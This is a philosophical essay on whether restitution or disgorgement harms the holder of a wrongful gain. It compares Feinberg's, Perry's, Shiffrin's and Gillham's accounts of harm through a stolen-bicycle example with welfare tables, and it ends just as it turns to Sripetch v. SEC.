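# Whether Undoing Wrongful Gains Harms Those Who Hold Them

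## Harm, interests and the point of comparison

A wrongful gain is a benefit that exists because someone violated another person's rights, such as a stolen bicycle, whoever has it now, or the profit on a fraud. Courts and governments can undo such gains through restitution, which returns a thing or its value to the person who lost it, or through disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up profits regardless of the victim's loss. The holder is the person or group that has the gain when it is undone, and both remedies leave the holder with less. A holder may be the wrongdoer or an innocent beneficiary, someone who gained from the wrong without committing it or knowing of it.

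It matters whether the holder's loss is a harm because people commonly think that harming someone needs a kind of justification that failing to benefit someone does not. The answer depends on what harm is, and philosophers have developed their definitions mostly to address other problems, chiefly the proper limits of the criminal law and the payment of damages.

### Setbacks and wrongs

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that society may coerce its members only to prevent harm to others. Under this "harm principle", neither a person's own good nor the mere immorality of an act is enough to justify coercion.

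Mill gave no general definition of harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* points out. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to supply one in *Harm to Others* (1984), the first of four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law. He began by separating two meanings of the word.

In one sense, to harm people is to set back their interests. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg says that a person has an interest, or stake, in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. "Welfare interests", such as health and enough money to live on, are things people need whatever else they are after. An "ulterior interest", such as writing a book or raising a family, is a long-range goal that someone values at least partly for its own sake. Wanting something, even badly, is not enough to create a stake in it. A football fan who has placed no bet may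 be miserable when the team loses, but has usually lost nothing. Feinberg also insists that a greedy and dishonest person can be well off, and that becoming honest need not be in that person's interest at all. The concept of an interest therefore does not by itself exclude a stake in something dishonestly got.

In the other sense, "A harmed B" means much the same as "A wronged B" or "A treated B unjustly". Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, which defends a modified version of Feinberg's view, illustrates the difference between the two senses with a pair of cases. A thief takes cash from a man's wallet, and a creditor takes the same cash from the same wallet, by prior agreement, to collect a debt. The man would rather keep the money both times, so both may set back his interests, but only the thief wrongs him. Clear examples of a wrong with no setback are harder to find. The usual candidate is the trespasser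 who walks through an empty house and disturbs nothing. Some legal theorists call this a wrong without a harm, but Cohen replies that the trespasser has set back the owner's interest in controlling who enters. The number of harmless wrongs seems to depend on how finely one divides people's interests.

On Feinberg's wrongful-setback account, a setback to someone's interests counts as a harm for the purposes of the harm principle only if it is also a wrong. A tennis professional who loses a final suffers a setback, possibly a terrible one, and so does a shopkeeper whose rival sells a better product. If those setbacks counted as harms, the harm principle would supply a reason to criminalize winning at tennis. Feinberg therefore excluded every setback that comes from justified or excused conduct.

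Another way to handle the tennis player's case is to count any serious setback as a harm and then ask whether it was justified. *On Liberty* may take this approach. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* takes Mill to hold that unsuccessful competitors do suffer harm, but that harm is only necessary for interference, never sufficient. The loser's setback is then a justified harm, a real harm that is permissible because of the reasons for imposing it. Both approaches permit tennis, but they differ on what the winner owes. If the loser suffered a justified harm, somebody has to be able to give the reasons for it, and the loser may still have some claim to sympathy or help, whereas if there was no harm, there is none to justify.

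Feinberg's choice has drawn steady criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worry that the wrong alone may provide the whole explanation, which would make harm nearly redundant. In *The harm principle*, Holtug (2002) considered several ways of building morality into the concept of harm and found none that yields a plausible version of the principle. These are objections to the account as a limit on law, though, and someone could accept them and still find it useful to pick out the overlap.

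### Feinberg's six conditions

Two years after the book, Feinberg (1986), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, tried to improve the analysis by testing it on "wrongful life" suits, in which a child born with a grave impairment sues over the negligence that led to its birth. Under the revised analysis, A harms B in the sense that concerns the law only if six conditions hold.

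1. A acts, in a sense wide enough to include omissions. This restricts the analysis to what people do. An earthquake causes enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but no statute can forbid one.
2. A's conduct is faulty in relation to the risks it creates for B, because A intends the bad result or is reckless or negligent about it. Blameless accidents drop out here, such as a careful driver's collision with a child who runs into the road.
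3. A has neither a justification nor an excuse. Someone who deliberately kills an attacker in self-defence intends the result, so it takes this further condition to exclude the case.
4. A's conduct causes an adverse effect on B's interest. A gunman who misses may be as wicked as one who hits, but the target of the miss has no wound to complain of.
5. A's conduct violates a right of B's. The grievance thereby belongs to B and not to the public at large. Feinberg suspected that this condition was redundant, on the ground that any adverse effect of an unjustified and unexcused act already violates a right, and kept it because he could not prove the point.
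6. B's interest is in a worse condition than it would have been in had A not acted as he did. This fixes what "adverse" means, by naming the situation with which to compare B's own.

Fault, the lack of a defence and the violation of a right are the most openly moral conditions, and Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that they belong in a definition of harm. Perry also suggests that the sixth condition is best read as an interpretation of the fourth. To know whether an effect is adverse, one must know what it is worse than.

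The wrongful life suits show how much the choice of comparison matters. One concerned a girl who lived only four years because of an inherited disease that a laboratory had negligently failed to detect in her parents. The argument on her behalf appealed to a normal life expectancy of 76.6 years. But Feinberg observes that her parents would not have conceived her if the laboratory had done its work properly. She would not have lived 76.6 years in either case, so the lost decades cannot measure what the laboratory did to her.

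### Worse than before, or worse than otherwise

Feinberg's sixth condition is one form of the counterfactual account of harm. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, states the general version: an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred. The account compares the actual course of events with one that never happened.

On the historical account, a person suffers harm only by ending up worse off than he or she actually was before. Some writers say "temporal" instead of "historical", and Perry speaks of "historical worsening".

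The two comparisons usually agree. If someone breaks your arm, you are worse off than you were before and worse off than you would otherwise have been. Feinberg separated them with an example in which A wrongfully detains B, a model, and so keeps her out of the Miss America Pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. When A releases her, she still has everything she had beforehand, so on Feinberg's telling she is no worse off than before the detention. She is, however, a million dollars worse off than she would have been. (The example concerns the prize, so it sets aside her hours of lost liberty, which seem in themselves to make her worse off than before.) Feinberg took it as plain that A harmed her, and hence that harm does not require a drop from an earlier level.

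Other cases count instead against the counterfactual account. Perry uses a 1927 Wisconsin case in which two separately started fires joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The owner is worse off than before, but no worse off than he would have been without the first fire, because the second would have destroyed the house anyway. The same reasoning applies to the second fire, so on the counterfactual account neither fire harmed him. Feinberg himself raised the case of a negligent taxi driver whose passenger breaks a leg in a collision, misses a flight and so escapes a crash that kills everyone on board.

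| What happens | Worse off than before? | Worse off than without the act? |
|---|---|---|
| A detains the contestant | No | Yes |
| One of two fires burns the house | Yes | No |
| The taxi driver breaks the passenger's leg | Yes | No, he would have died |
| A detains the contestant just before another gang would have | No | No |

In the last row, Feinberg found it obvious that A harms the contestant, although A's act meets neither test, so joining the tests with an "or" does not help. His solution was to keep the counterfactual test but apply it over a stretch of time. Between the taxi accident and the plane crash, the passenger was worse off than he would have been, and that interval, however short, makes the driver a harmer. Perry objects that nothing in a counterfactual test justifies ending the comparison before the crash. He argues that the comparison should cover everything that would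 have happened, and that the passenger is then better off even before the plane goes down.

Part of this difficulty comes from adding up a person's interests. Feinberg thought that they combine into one overall interest. Zhou instead defines harming "pro tanto", or in some respect, so an event may harm a person in one way and benefit them in another. In Cohen's example, I secretly take $1 a day from your bank account while Warren Buffett, unknown to either of us, pays in $100 a day. After a week you are $693 richer, but Cohen says I have still harmed you, because the harm is the event of taking the money, not the state in which you end up. That seems right about the taking, and it means that someone who is better off on balance may still have been harmed.

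### Harm as a bad condition

Both accounts so far define harm by comparison, an approach the philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects. On a non-comparative account, harm is a bad condition, whatever the person's condition was earlier or would have been otherwise. Standard examples are pain, disease, injury and premature death. *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (Shiffrin 2012) argues that comparative models identify the wrong things as harms and cannot explain why preventing harm seems to matter more than providing benefits of similar or even greater size. If harming someone is just making them worse off and benefiting them is just making them better off, it is hard to see why a harm should matter more than a benefit of the same size.

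Suppose a surgeon amputates a crushed leg to save the patient's life. The patient is better off overall than she would have been without the operation, so on a counterfactual account of harm, the surgeon has not harmed her. Shiffrin thinks the surgeon has harmed her, because losing the leg calls for pain relief and a prosthetic, and amputating it required the kind of reasons needed to justify inflicting harm. The surgeon had those reasons and did nothing wrong.

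Shiffrin also gives an example closer to questions of property, in which a billionaire loses some money. On a comparative account that requires only a drop in well-being, this is a harm, which strikes many people as odd. Adding a threshold, so that only conditions below some minimum level of well-being count, makes it difficult to say that a billionaire with a broken leg has been harmed, since he may still be comfortably above the minimum. The non-comparative account avoids both results because it defines harm by the condition the person is in. But it needs a list of bad conditions, or a principle for making one, and Shiffrin only suggests that harm is connected with a person's autonomy. It is not obvious whether the mere loss of a possession belongs on the list.

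### Two baselines

Any comparison needs a baseline, a situation with which to compare the person's actual one. The counterfactual account takes it from an alternative course of events, and the historical account takes it from the past. Both leave open whether to use that situation as it was (or would have been) or as it ought to have been.

Cohen calls this "the baseline problem" and illustrates it with a man in a boat who turns away from a woman drowning in a lake. People who measure harm from a normal life on dry land can say that he sets back her interests. Cohen, who thinks we must take people as we find them, says that the man acts wrongly but doesn't harm her, because her interests were already set back when he came along.

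Two baselines matter most for wrongful gains. The status quo baseline is what the holder has just before someone undoes the gain, or would keep if nobody did anything. The entitlement baseline is what the holder would have if everyone had respected everyone's rights. Joseph Raz, another major defender of a harm principle, used a baseline of the second sort. Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* quotes a 1986 passage in which Raz says that one can harm people by denying them what is due to them, so that they are worse off than they should then be, even if no worse off than they were. Feinberg moved toward this kind of baseline in a footnote about a negligent doctor who improves a patient's health, but by less than competent treatment would have done. The patient is better off than he was before, and better off than he would have been without treatment. Feinberg conceded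 that, to count the patient as harmed, the sixth condition should perhaps compare his state with what it would have been had the doctor acted as she should have.

The choice of baseline is separate from the choice between the historical and the counterfactual account. Suppose a worker's contract entitles her to $500 a week, but her employer has unlawfully been paying her $400 and this week raises it to $450. On the historical account, she is $50 better off compared with what she got last week, and $50 worse off compared with what she should have got. On the counterfactual account, she is $50 better off compared with the $400 she would have had without the raise, and $50 worse off compared with the $500 she would have had if the employer had honoured the contract. Whether she gains or loses therefore depends on the baseline, whichever account is used. In the beauty contestant case, the baseline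 was factual throughout, and the verdict changed with the account.

The entitlement baseline is above the status quo for the worker, but usually below it for the holder of a wrongful gain. Much of the disagreement over particular cases comes from this gap between what the holder has and what they are entitled to.

The entitlement baseline is also distinct from Feinberg's moral conditions. Both bring rights into the definition of harm, but at different stages. The baseline determines whether there is a setback at all. Feinberg's conditions (fault, the lack of a defence and the violation of a right) then determine whether that setback counts as a harm. Someone who measures from the status quo can therefore find a large setback and still deny that it is a harm in Feinberg's sense, because it wrongs nobody.

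One objection to moral baselines is that they rule out deserved harm by definition. Shiffrin raises it against the proposal that people suffer harm only if they are worse off than they "deservedly" were or would have been. People who think that a criminal deserves prison still tend to think that prison harms him, and they want reasons for imprisoning him beyond the fact that he deserves it. Desert is not quite the same as entitlement, but the objection applies to both. If a baseline is set by what a person has a right to, then no loss down to that level can be a harm, however much it hurts. Critics also object that such a baseline is circular because it presupposes the entitlements in dispute.

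### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The counterfactual account is still dominant, and its critics have changed their line of attack. Older objections relied on unusual cases, such as the doomed plane and the two fires, which a defender could accept as flaws in an otherwise good theory. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (*Synthese*), Wingårdh (2026) grants that such objections have limited force but argues that the account fails in most standard cases, because in those cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been.

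If a man in a bar had not thrown a punch, he might have walked out, or he might have thrown a harder one a second later. Perhaps no fact settles which he would have done. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, had already reached a similar conclusion from physics. They argue that if physical processes are as chancy as the best theories suggest, then on the standard treatment of counterfactuals the value of any event for a person ranges indeterminately from terrible harm to great benefit. A defender of the account could stipulate the alternative, for instance that the man stands still, but choosing what to stipulate is again choosing a baseline. Daniel Immerman's "worse than nothing" account takes a similar approach, and Johansson and Risberg reply in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that it fails when an agent does several things at once.

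It is less clear how far Wingårdh's objection applies to property disputes. If a court leaves a painting with a museum, the museum will have it tomorrow, and that part of the alternative is about as definite as a hypothetical can be. How the museum would be faring in twenty years is much less definite.

*The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2026), also in *Synthese*, raises a new objection to the counterfactual account, based on cases in which one cause forestalls another or two causes are each sufficient for the effect. It argues that philosophers have missed the real significance of these cases. Others question the vocabulary that all sides inherited from Feinberg. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025) deny that harms are the same as setbacks to interests and connect harm with needs, in a sense that applies even to organisms without consciousness.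 Alastair Norcross goes further, concluding that, strictly speaking, no acts really harm, and that talk of harm makes sense only relative to a context. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him.

Most writers had rejected the historical account because of cases like the beauty contestant, but it has new defenders. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, thinks that these cases no longer count against it once we distinguish suffering harm from doing harm. He combines it with a non-comparative account because neither alone classifies every harm correctly. Zhou defends a simpler formula, on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes that person to be worse off than before. This formula relies on causation where Feinberg relied on a counterfactual, so it can explain the case of the two fires, since each contributed to the loss of a house that was standing that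 morning. Zhou's account still requires a judgment about causes, but it makes the comparison with something that the person actually had.

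## A thief made to give back a stolen bicycle

Suppose Tom steals Vera's bicycle and rides it for a month, until the police make him give it back. Suppose also that one scale can measure how well each of them is doing. The bicycle is worth 5 points to Tom, who gets to work faster on it, and 8 to Vera, who relies on it more.

| | Tom | Vera | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 50 | 60 | 110 |
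| After the theft | 55 | 52 | 107 |
| After the return | 50 | 60 | 110 |

On the status quo baseline, the return makes Tom worse off by 5. He had 55 just before the police came, and he would have kept it if they had stayed away. On the entitlement baseline, the return makes him no worse off, because he would have been at 50 if he had respected Vera's right to her bicycle. He was also at 50 before the theft. The entitlement baseline and his position before the theft match here because nothing else happens to Tom during the month. If he had also earned a promotion worth 3, the return would take him from 58 to 53. His entitlement baseline would then be 53, while his position before the theft would still be 50.

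The result also depends on which event we ask about. On the historical account, a version of which Perry defends, Tom drops from 55 to 50 if the event is the return, but starts and finishes at 50 if it is the whole episode, from the theft to the return. The counterfactual account leaves the same choice open. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* argues that the account's comparisons are sensitive to context, as claims about what would have happened usually are. So the whole episode can leave Tom no worse off even if the police's action, which is the event in dispute, left him worse off on the day they came.

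The idea that a thief in Tom's position comes out even goes back at least to Aristotle. Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* compares a judge to someone who finds a line cut into unequal parts, takes from the longer part whatever exceeds half, and adds it to the shorter. Aristotle says that people who trade and end up with just what belongs to them "neither lose nor gain". He describes justice after a wrong in similar terms, as having an equal amount before and after, so he is measuring from the time before the wrong. The comparison fits the bicycle better than the welfare figures, because Tom returns the same bicycle he took, but his 5 points do not match Vera's 8. Aristotle also calls what the judge takes away a "gain", so even on his account the wrongdoer gives something up.

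The figures also leave out the wrong. According to *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, the violation of a right has two parts, a harm and a wrong, and the wrong consists in disrespect for the victim as a moral equal. Repairing one does not repair the other, so Vera may still be owed an apology even when she is back at 60.

### Three verdicts on his loss

One view of Tom's 5 points is that he has no interest that counts in keeping the bicycle. Another is that returning it sets back one of his interests but does not wrong him, so it does not harm him in Feinberg's sense. A third is that returning it harms him but is justified.

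All three allow the police to take the bicycle, so their differences show only when Vera has nothing at stake. Suppose she is abroad until Friday evening. The police can collect the bicycle on Monday and put it in a storeroom, or they can collect it on Friday morning. Either way, the cost is the same and she will find the bicycle in her hallway in the same condition. She tells the police by phone that she doesn't mind which day they choose. Waiting until Friday would give Tom four more days of riding. Is that any reason to wait?

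Anyone who thinks that it is no reason can find support in *A Theory of Justice* (1999), by the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls holds that the principles of justice are those people would agree on before they knew their own particular aims, and that in agreeing to them, people also undertake not to press claims that the principles rule out. For example, someone who discovers that he enjoys seeing others with less liberty than himself has no claim to that enjoyment, however intense, because "the interests requiring the violation of justice have no value". Rawls contrasts this with utilitarianism, which gives some weight to satisfying any desire, whatever it is for.

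If just principles include ownership of things like bicycles, the argument carries over to Tom. He benefits from the same rules that protect Vera, and he cannot then list his enjoyment of her bicycle among the costs of enforcing them. There is a good practical point behind this. If a thief's enjoyment counted in favour of letting him keep the loot, he would improve his case by enjoying it more. On this view the police may as well toss a coin between Monday and Friday. (Perhaps Vera's answer on the telephone amounts to permission, in which case riding until Friday no longer requires an injustice. But then it counts because she allowed it.)

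But "no value" could mean that Tom's interest gives him no claim on anyone, which is what Rawls needs for a theory of just institutions. It could also mean that the bicycle was never any good to Tom, which is much harder to believe. Socrates and the Stoics believed something like this, since they held that damage to one's character is the only real harm. Their view is an extreme form of the "ideal-regarding" theory of interests that Feinberg describes, on which a person's good includes having an excellent character, whether or not he wants one. The Stoic Epictetus thought it redundant to punish a depraved criminal, who suffers enough by being that sort of person. If this view is right, losing the bicycle does not harm Tom, and it may benefit him if the experience improves his character.

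Feinberg rejects this theory because he thinks a bad character harms only people who already care about having a good one. That seems right about Tom, who got to work faster for a month. His case also differs from Rawls's example of a person who enjoys other people's subjection. That person wants the injustice itself, whereas Tom would have been just as happy on a bicycle he had bought. His interest in getting about is ordinary, and only the means he chose were wrong. So Tom can have no claim to the bicycle and still be set back by losing it.

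Feinberg's verdict on Tom follows from that distinction. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) calls setbacks that violate nobody's rights "non-wrongful harms", and gives setbacks a person has consented to as an example. Tom did not consent, but returning the bicycle violates no right of his, because he has no right to it. The police also have a justification, so the return fails at least two of Feinberg's six conditions.

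Feinberg can exclude Tom's loss for the same reason as the tennis player's. If it counted as a harm under the harm principle, legislators would have some reason, however weak, to make it a crime for owners to recover stolen bicycles. It seems better to say they have no such reason, and Feinberg can say so while granting that Tom loses something.

Making Tom hand over the bicycle is also coercion, and on Mill's principle coercion needs a harm to justify it. The relevant harm is Vera's, but it has already happened, and Mill wrote about preventing harm. Cohen assumes that the principle also permits putting harms right. If we may stop John on his way to fetch a gun, and may pull him off Bill while John is punching him, it would be odd if we could do nothing once John had finished.

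The wrongful-setback account does not settle whether the officer should act on Monday or Friday, because it concerns reasons for criminal laws. Feinberg recognizes a setback of 5, and his account does not rule out a considerate officer waiting until Friday because of it.

On the counterfactual account, returning the bicycle harms Tom, since he has 50 and would otherwise have had 55, but the harm is permissible because it gives Vera back what is hers. This verdict is attractive partly because it explains who should bear an unavoidable loss. In *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, McMahan discusses a person who is at fault for bringing a child into existence with a harmful condition that costly therapy could relieve. Either the child goes on suffering or the person at fault loses money paying for the therapy. McMahan describes both outcomes as harms and holds that justice assigns the harm to the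 person who made it unavoidable. Likewise, after the theft, either Tom or Vera must go without the bicycle, and it should be Tom because he created that situation.

The parallel is imperfect because a person who pays for therapy may use honestly earned money, while Tom is giving up only what he took. McMahan's case therefore shows that repairing a wrong can harm the person who repairs it, but not that giving up the gain itself does.

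If the return is a justified harm, it must count for something, though perhaps less than the same loss to an innocent person. *The Limits of Self-Defense* describes a woman who can stop a would-be murderer either by breaking his arm or in a way that spares him but breaks a bystander's finger. She ought to break his arm, though that is the greater harm, because he has made himself liable to defensive harm and the bystander has not. By the same reasoning, the police should prefer a recovery in which Tom loses 5 to one in which an uninvolved neighbour loses 1. But this kind of liability is a reason to shift harm from the innocent to the culpable, not a reason to choose the worse of two options when both harm only the culpable person. So if Tom's loss has any weight, the police should come on Friday.

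I doubt many people feel much inclined to favor Friday. That might be because losing a wrongful gain doesn't matter at all, but it might also be because four days' use of a bicycle matters little.

### Perry's objection and Feinberg's purpose

Perry mainly objects that Feinberg puts questions about blame and payment into the definition of harm. Whether A was at fault, had a justification or violated a right may well settle whether A deserves criticism or has to pay damages, but not whether B suffered harm. Perry says we need moral argument to decide what is good or bad for B, but that argument mostly concerns what happened to B, not how it happened. "A broken leg is a broken leg", even if another person broke it. He allows some exceptions for injuries to dignity, where another person's deliberate act is part of what makes the injury so bad.

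Perry alters Feinberg's story of the detained beauty contestant. Instead of detaining her, A tells her, innocently and without carelessness, that the pageant is in Atlantic City, when for some obscure reason the organizers are holding it in Houston. She goes to the wrong city and loses her chance. A did nothing wrong and violated none of her rights, but Perry thinks he still harmed her by depriving her of a valuable option.

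Tom also loses the option of cycling to work. Suppose a second thief had stolen the bicycle from him an hour before the police arrived. Tom would still have dropped from 55 to 50. If the second thief harmed him, it is hard to see how the police did not, since they leave him in the same position. The police, unlike the thief, have a good reason for taking the bicycle, but on Perry's view that bears on whether they should have taken it.

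This doesn't quite commit Perry to saying that Tom is harmed. On his account, a worsening is necessary for harm but not sufficient, since it must affect a relevant interest and may have to be more than trivial. He distinguishes core interests, such as health and autonomy, from secondary interests, which we protect for the sake of the core ones. He thinks the interest in having one's land to oneself is secondary, so a trespass that disturbs neither privacy nor autonomy is harmless. If possession of a bicycle is also a secondary interest, whether losing it harms Tom depends on whether it leaves him less able to live as he wants. It does slightly, so on Perry's view Tom most likely suffers a small harm.

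Feinberg did not answer this objection in the works discussed here, but he would probably reply that he was defining harm for one purpose. "Non-wrongful harms" was his own phrase, so he could tell Perry that Tom suffers a harm in the ordinary sense, and that legislators still need a narrower sense to decide which setbacks they may use the criminal law to prevent. If so, much of the disagreement is about the word "harm". Joseph Raz used the word differently again. In a passage that Tahzib quotes, Raz holds that "causing harm" means in part that the act is "prima facie wrong", or wrong unless something defeats the presumption. Anyone who says in Raz's sense that the police harm Tom is therefore accusing them of something, even if they have an excellent defence.

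The reply works well for the harm principle and less well beyond it. Feinberg meant his six conditions to analyze the harm that concerns both civil and criminal law, and civil courts sometimes impose strict liability, which makes people pay for damage they caused without fault. Perry points out that if harm requires fault by definition, such a rule cannot be a rule about harm. Strict liability may be a bad idea, but a definition cannot show that it is. Similarly, a definition built for legislators cannot settle how considerately the police should treat Tom, because that is not a question about what legislators may criminalize.

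### Gillham on losing an unjust advantage

So far, Tom has given the bicycle back because the police made him. Suppose instead that he returns it to Vera because he is ashamed. His welfare still falls from 55 to 50, so on the counterfactual account he has harmed himself.

Gillham (2022), in *Willingly Making Reparations, Loss of Unjust Advantage, and Counterfactual Comparative Harm*, thinks this sort of result counts against the account. His own example is a person who willingly pays money as reparation for a wrong. The payer would have been better off without paying, so on the counterfactual account he harms himself by paying. Gillham finds that unattractive but admits that his intuition might be mistaken, so he adds an argument with roughly the following steps.

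1. Someone who willingly makes reparations loses an unjust advantage.
2. Losing an unjust advantage does not harm the person who loses it.
3. So willingly making reparations does not harm the person who makes them.
4. The counterfactual account implies that it does.
5. So anyone who accepts the second step, or the conclusion in the third, has to reject the account.

Gillham considers several objections and concedes that some do more damage to his argument than others, so his conclusion is modest. He concludes that the counterfactual account is "at least prima facie unattractive", and that people who deny that reparations harm the payer, or that losing an unjust advantage harms the loser, cannot consistently hold any version of the account he examines. Because this second claim is about consistency, a defender of the account can accept it and give up the belief that losing an unjust advantage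 does not harm the loser.

The argument depends mainly on the second step, which is also where the verdicts on Tom differ. One possible support for it is the entitlement baseline, against which returning the bicycle counts as zero loss to Tom. But a defender of the counterfactual account will ask why an advantage should be left out of the comparison because it was unjust. Another possible support is Rawls's claim about interests that require injustice, but this shows at most that Tom has no claim to his 5 points.

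Willing reparation is also a poor test because a person who gives back a stolen bicycle unprompted probably cares about being honest. Feinberg would say that this person has a stake in good character, so the return may advance one of his interests while it sets back another. If relief and self-respect are worth 7 to Tom, he ends the evening at 57, and on the counterfactual account he has benefited on balance. This may be part of why it sounds wrong to say that he has harmed himself. The sullen Tom who gives up the bicycle only because an officer is standing over him is a better test, and the claim that he loses nothing is less appealing in his case.

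The most direct reply to Gillham is that a justified harm is still a harm. Paying what one owes is not foolish or disturbed, as the term "self-harm" suggests, but this may only show that the payer had good reason to accept the loss. Feinberg claimed that a rescuer who can save a person's life only by breaking that person's arm does no harm, because the benefit of the rescue outweighs the broken arm. Perry and Shiffrin reply, as Shiffrin does about the surgeon, that the benefit justifies the harm without cancelling it. Likewise, Tom's obligation to return Vera's bicycle should not cancel his loss.

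I think this reply succeeds against anyone who infers that Tom isn't harmed because returning the bicycle was right. It is weaker against Gillham, whose claim is about what Tom loses. The person in the arm example owned the arm, but Tom never owned the bicycle. Someone can consistently hold that justified harms are still harms and that losing another person's property isn't a harm at all.

Defenders of the counterfactual account can also accept that Tom is harmed but deny that this matters much. The philosopher Neil Feit has developed the most elaborate version of this defence, which gives harm a smaller role in moral reasoning than philosophers usually assume. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that the defence fails. One drawback of Feit's approach is that, if the harm to Tom makes little difference, the counterfactual account and Gillham's view have nearly the same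 implications for what the police should do, and calling the return a "harm" no longer serves as the special warning that made people care about the word.

### A broken arm, a sold bicycle and a box of medicine

In the plain case, Tom ends up exactly at his entitlement baseline. Small changes to the story push him below it.

| What happens | Tom afterwards | Below the status quo (55) | Below his entitlement (50) |
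|---|---|---|---|
| He hands over the bicycle | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| An officer breaks his arm while taking it | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| He had sold his own bicycle | 46 | 9 | 4 |

When an officer breaks Tom's arm while recovering the bicycle, Tom loses 15 points. Five of these are the gain he should never have had. The other 10 are harm from the manner of recovery, because the rough recovery leaves him at 40 and a gentle one would have left him at 50. We can count those 10 without settling the argument about wrongful gains. Tom's interest in an unbroken arm does not require any violation of justice, so Rawls's exclusion does not apply, and the broken arm leaves him worse off than he was before the theft. A broken arm is also bad in itself, as Shiffrin's non-comparative account requires. In *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, the degree of a harm depends on how serious the interest is and how far it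 is set back, and bodily integrity ranks well above small conveniences such as a parking space.

On Feinberg's account, the answer depends on whether the officer's force is justified. If Tom has already let go of the bicycle and the officer breaks his arm in anger, the officer violates Tom's rights, and the 10 points are a harm in the full sense. If Tom clings to the bicycle, the officer can free it in no other way, and this much force is permissible (for a bicycle it probably isn't), then the officer has a justification, and Feinberg has to say that Tom suffers a setback of 15 points but no harm. Feinberg cannot treat this case as he treats the rescuer's, because breaking the arm of the rescuer's victim saved the victim's own life, while the benefit of this recovery goes to Vera. Perry's objection is most persuasive in this version, because it is harder to deny that Tom's broken arm is a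 harm than to deny that his lost bicycle rides are.

Tom's duty to return the bicycle doesn't settle how much force other people may use on him. *Defensive and Remedial Liability* distinguishes the question of when a person has a duty to pay compensation from that of when others may impose "harm, burden or cost" on that person. Perhaps others may do so only when the person has such a duty, but that needs an argument. Even then, Tom's duty to return the bicycle wouldn't by itself make it permissible to break his arm.

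In the next variation, Tom assumes he can keep Vera's bicycle and sells his own. He soon spends the money, but while he has the stolen bicycle he is still at 55. After the return he has no bicycle, and he falls to 46. He is now worse off than before the theft and below his entitlement baseline, since he would still have his own bicycle if he had left Vera's alone. The police handled him gently, so the extra loss of 4 points comes from his reliance on the gain.

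Perry's misdirected contestant also lost something by relying on a false assumption, but A had induced her to rely on it, whereas nobody induced Tom. He knew that the bicycle was Vera's, so the 4 points seem to be a real loss that he brought on himself, and they give him no complaint against her. Reliance would be different for someone who did not know the bicycle was stolen. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2021* (2021) discuss an innocent man who received a stolen bicycle as a gift. Returning it leaves him no worse off than he would have been without the gift, but according to the notes, this is because he gave up nothing of value for it.

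The reliance case is also where the weight of the original 5 points can change a decision. Someone who simply adds up welfare will notice that Vera gains 8 from the return and Tom loses 9, so that the total falls from 107 to 106. On that reckoning Tom should keep the bicycle. If we leave out the 5 points of wrongful gain and count only the 4 from reliance, the return comes out ahead, 8 to 4. Most people will say that Vera should get her bicycle back because it is hers, whatever the totals are, and Rawls and Feinberg would both agree. But for anyone who does weigh gains against losses, it matters a good deal whether the loss of a wrongful gain goes on the scale. If it does, a thief can strengthen his position by selling what he owns before the police arrive. (Leaving out the 5 points would not rescue the recovery that breaks Tom's arm, which costs him a further 10 to give Vera 8.)

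The last variation shows that we cannot always set the gain aside like this and count only what is left over. Suppose that Tom stole a box of tablets and has since come down with a disease that will kill him unless he takes them. If the police quietly remove the box from his shelf, there is no rough handling or reliance to count. Tom loses only the gain, but he will die as a result.

Taking the tablets from Tom, who will die without them, is as great a harm as there is on the counterfactual account. It is equally great on the historical account, since Tom was alive and had the tablets beforehand. On the entitlement baseline the harm appears to be zero, because if Tom had respected Vera's rights, he would have fallen ill with no tablets and died anyway. This baseline seems to leave something out, since it counts his death as no greater a harm than the loss of a stolen bicycle.

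It may have left out one of Tom's rights. Feinberg argued that the law may require people to carry out easy rescues. Henberg, in *Taming the Beast*, a review of *Harm to Others*, explains how this fits with the harm principle. An unexpected gift of $100 raises someone above a normal level of well-being, so withholding it harms nobody. Saving someone from imminent death only restores him to that level, and on Feinberg's view a person who could easily save him and refuses has harmed him. Henberg thinks it is harder to show that a stranger has a right to be rescued at all. If there is such a right, and if Vera keeps the tablets only as a precaution and can replace them tomorrow, then Tom is entitled to them today, even if he is a thief, though he still owes her a new box. His entitlement baseline then includes staying alive, so taking the tablets harms him on that measure too.

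If Vera has the same disease and there is only one box, giving it up would not be an easy rescue, and Tom has no right to it. McMahan's principle about who should bear an unavoidable harm does not obviously help, because a death was unavoidable since two people fell ill and there was medicine for one, not because of Tom's theft. Vera should have the medicine because it is hers. On the entitlement baseline, Tom's loss is then zero again, though he is dying. Perry suggests that the existence of a serious evil, such as illness, often has moral priority whether or not the evil meets the definition of a harm. If that is right, the officers who return the box to Vera still have an urgent reason to look for another one.

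## A fraudster ordered to pay over his profits: Sripetch v. SEC

Tom gained exactly what Vera lost, but a fraudster's gain may match no loss, or none that anyone can prove. Ongkaruck Sripetch of Los Angeles relied on this point when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asked a court to make him pay over his profits.

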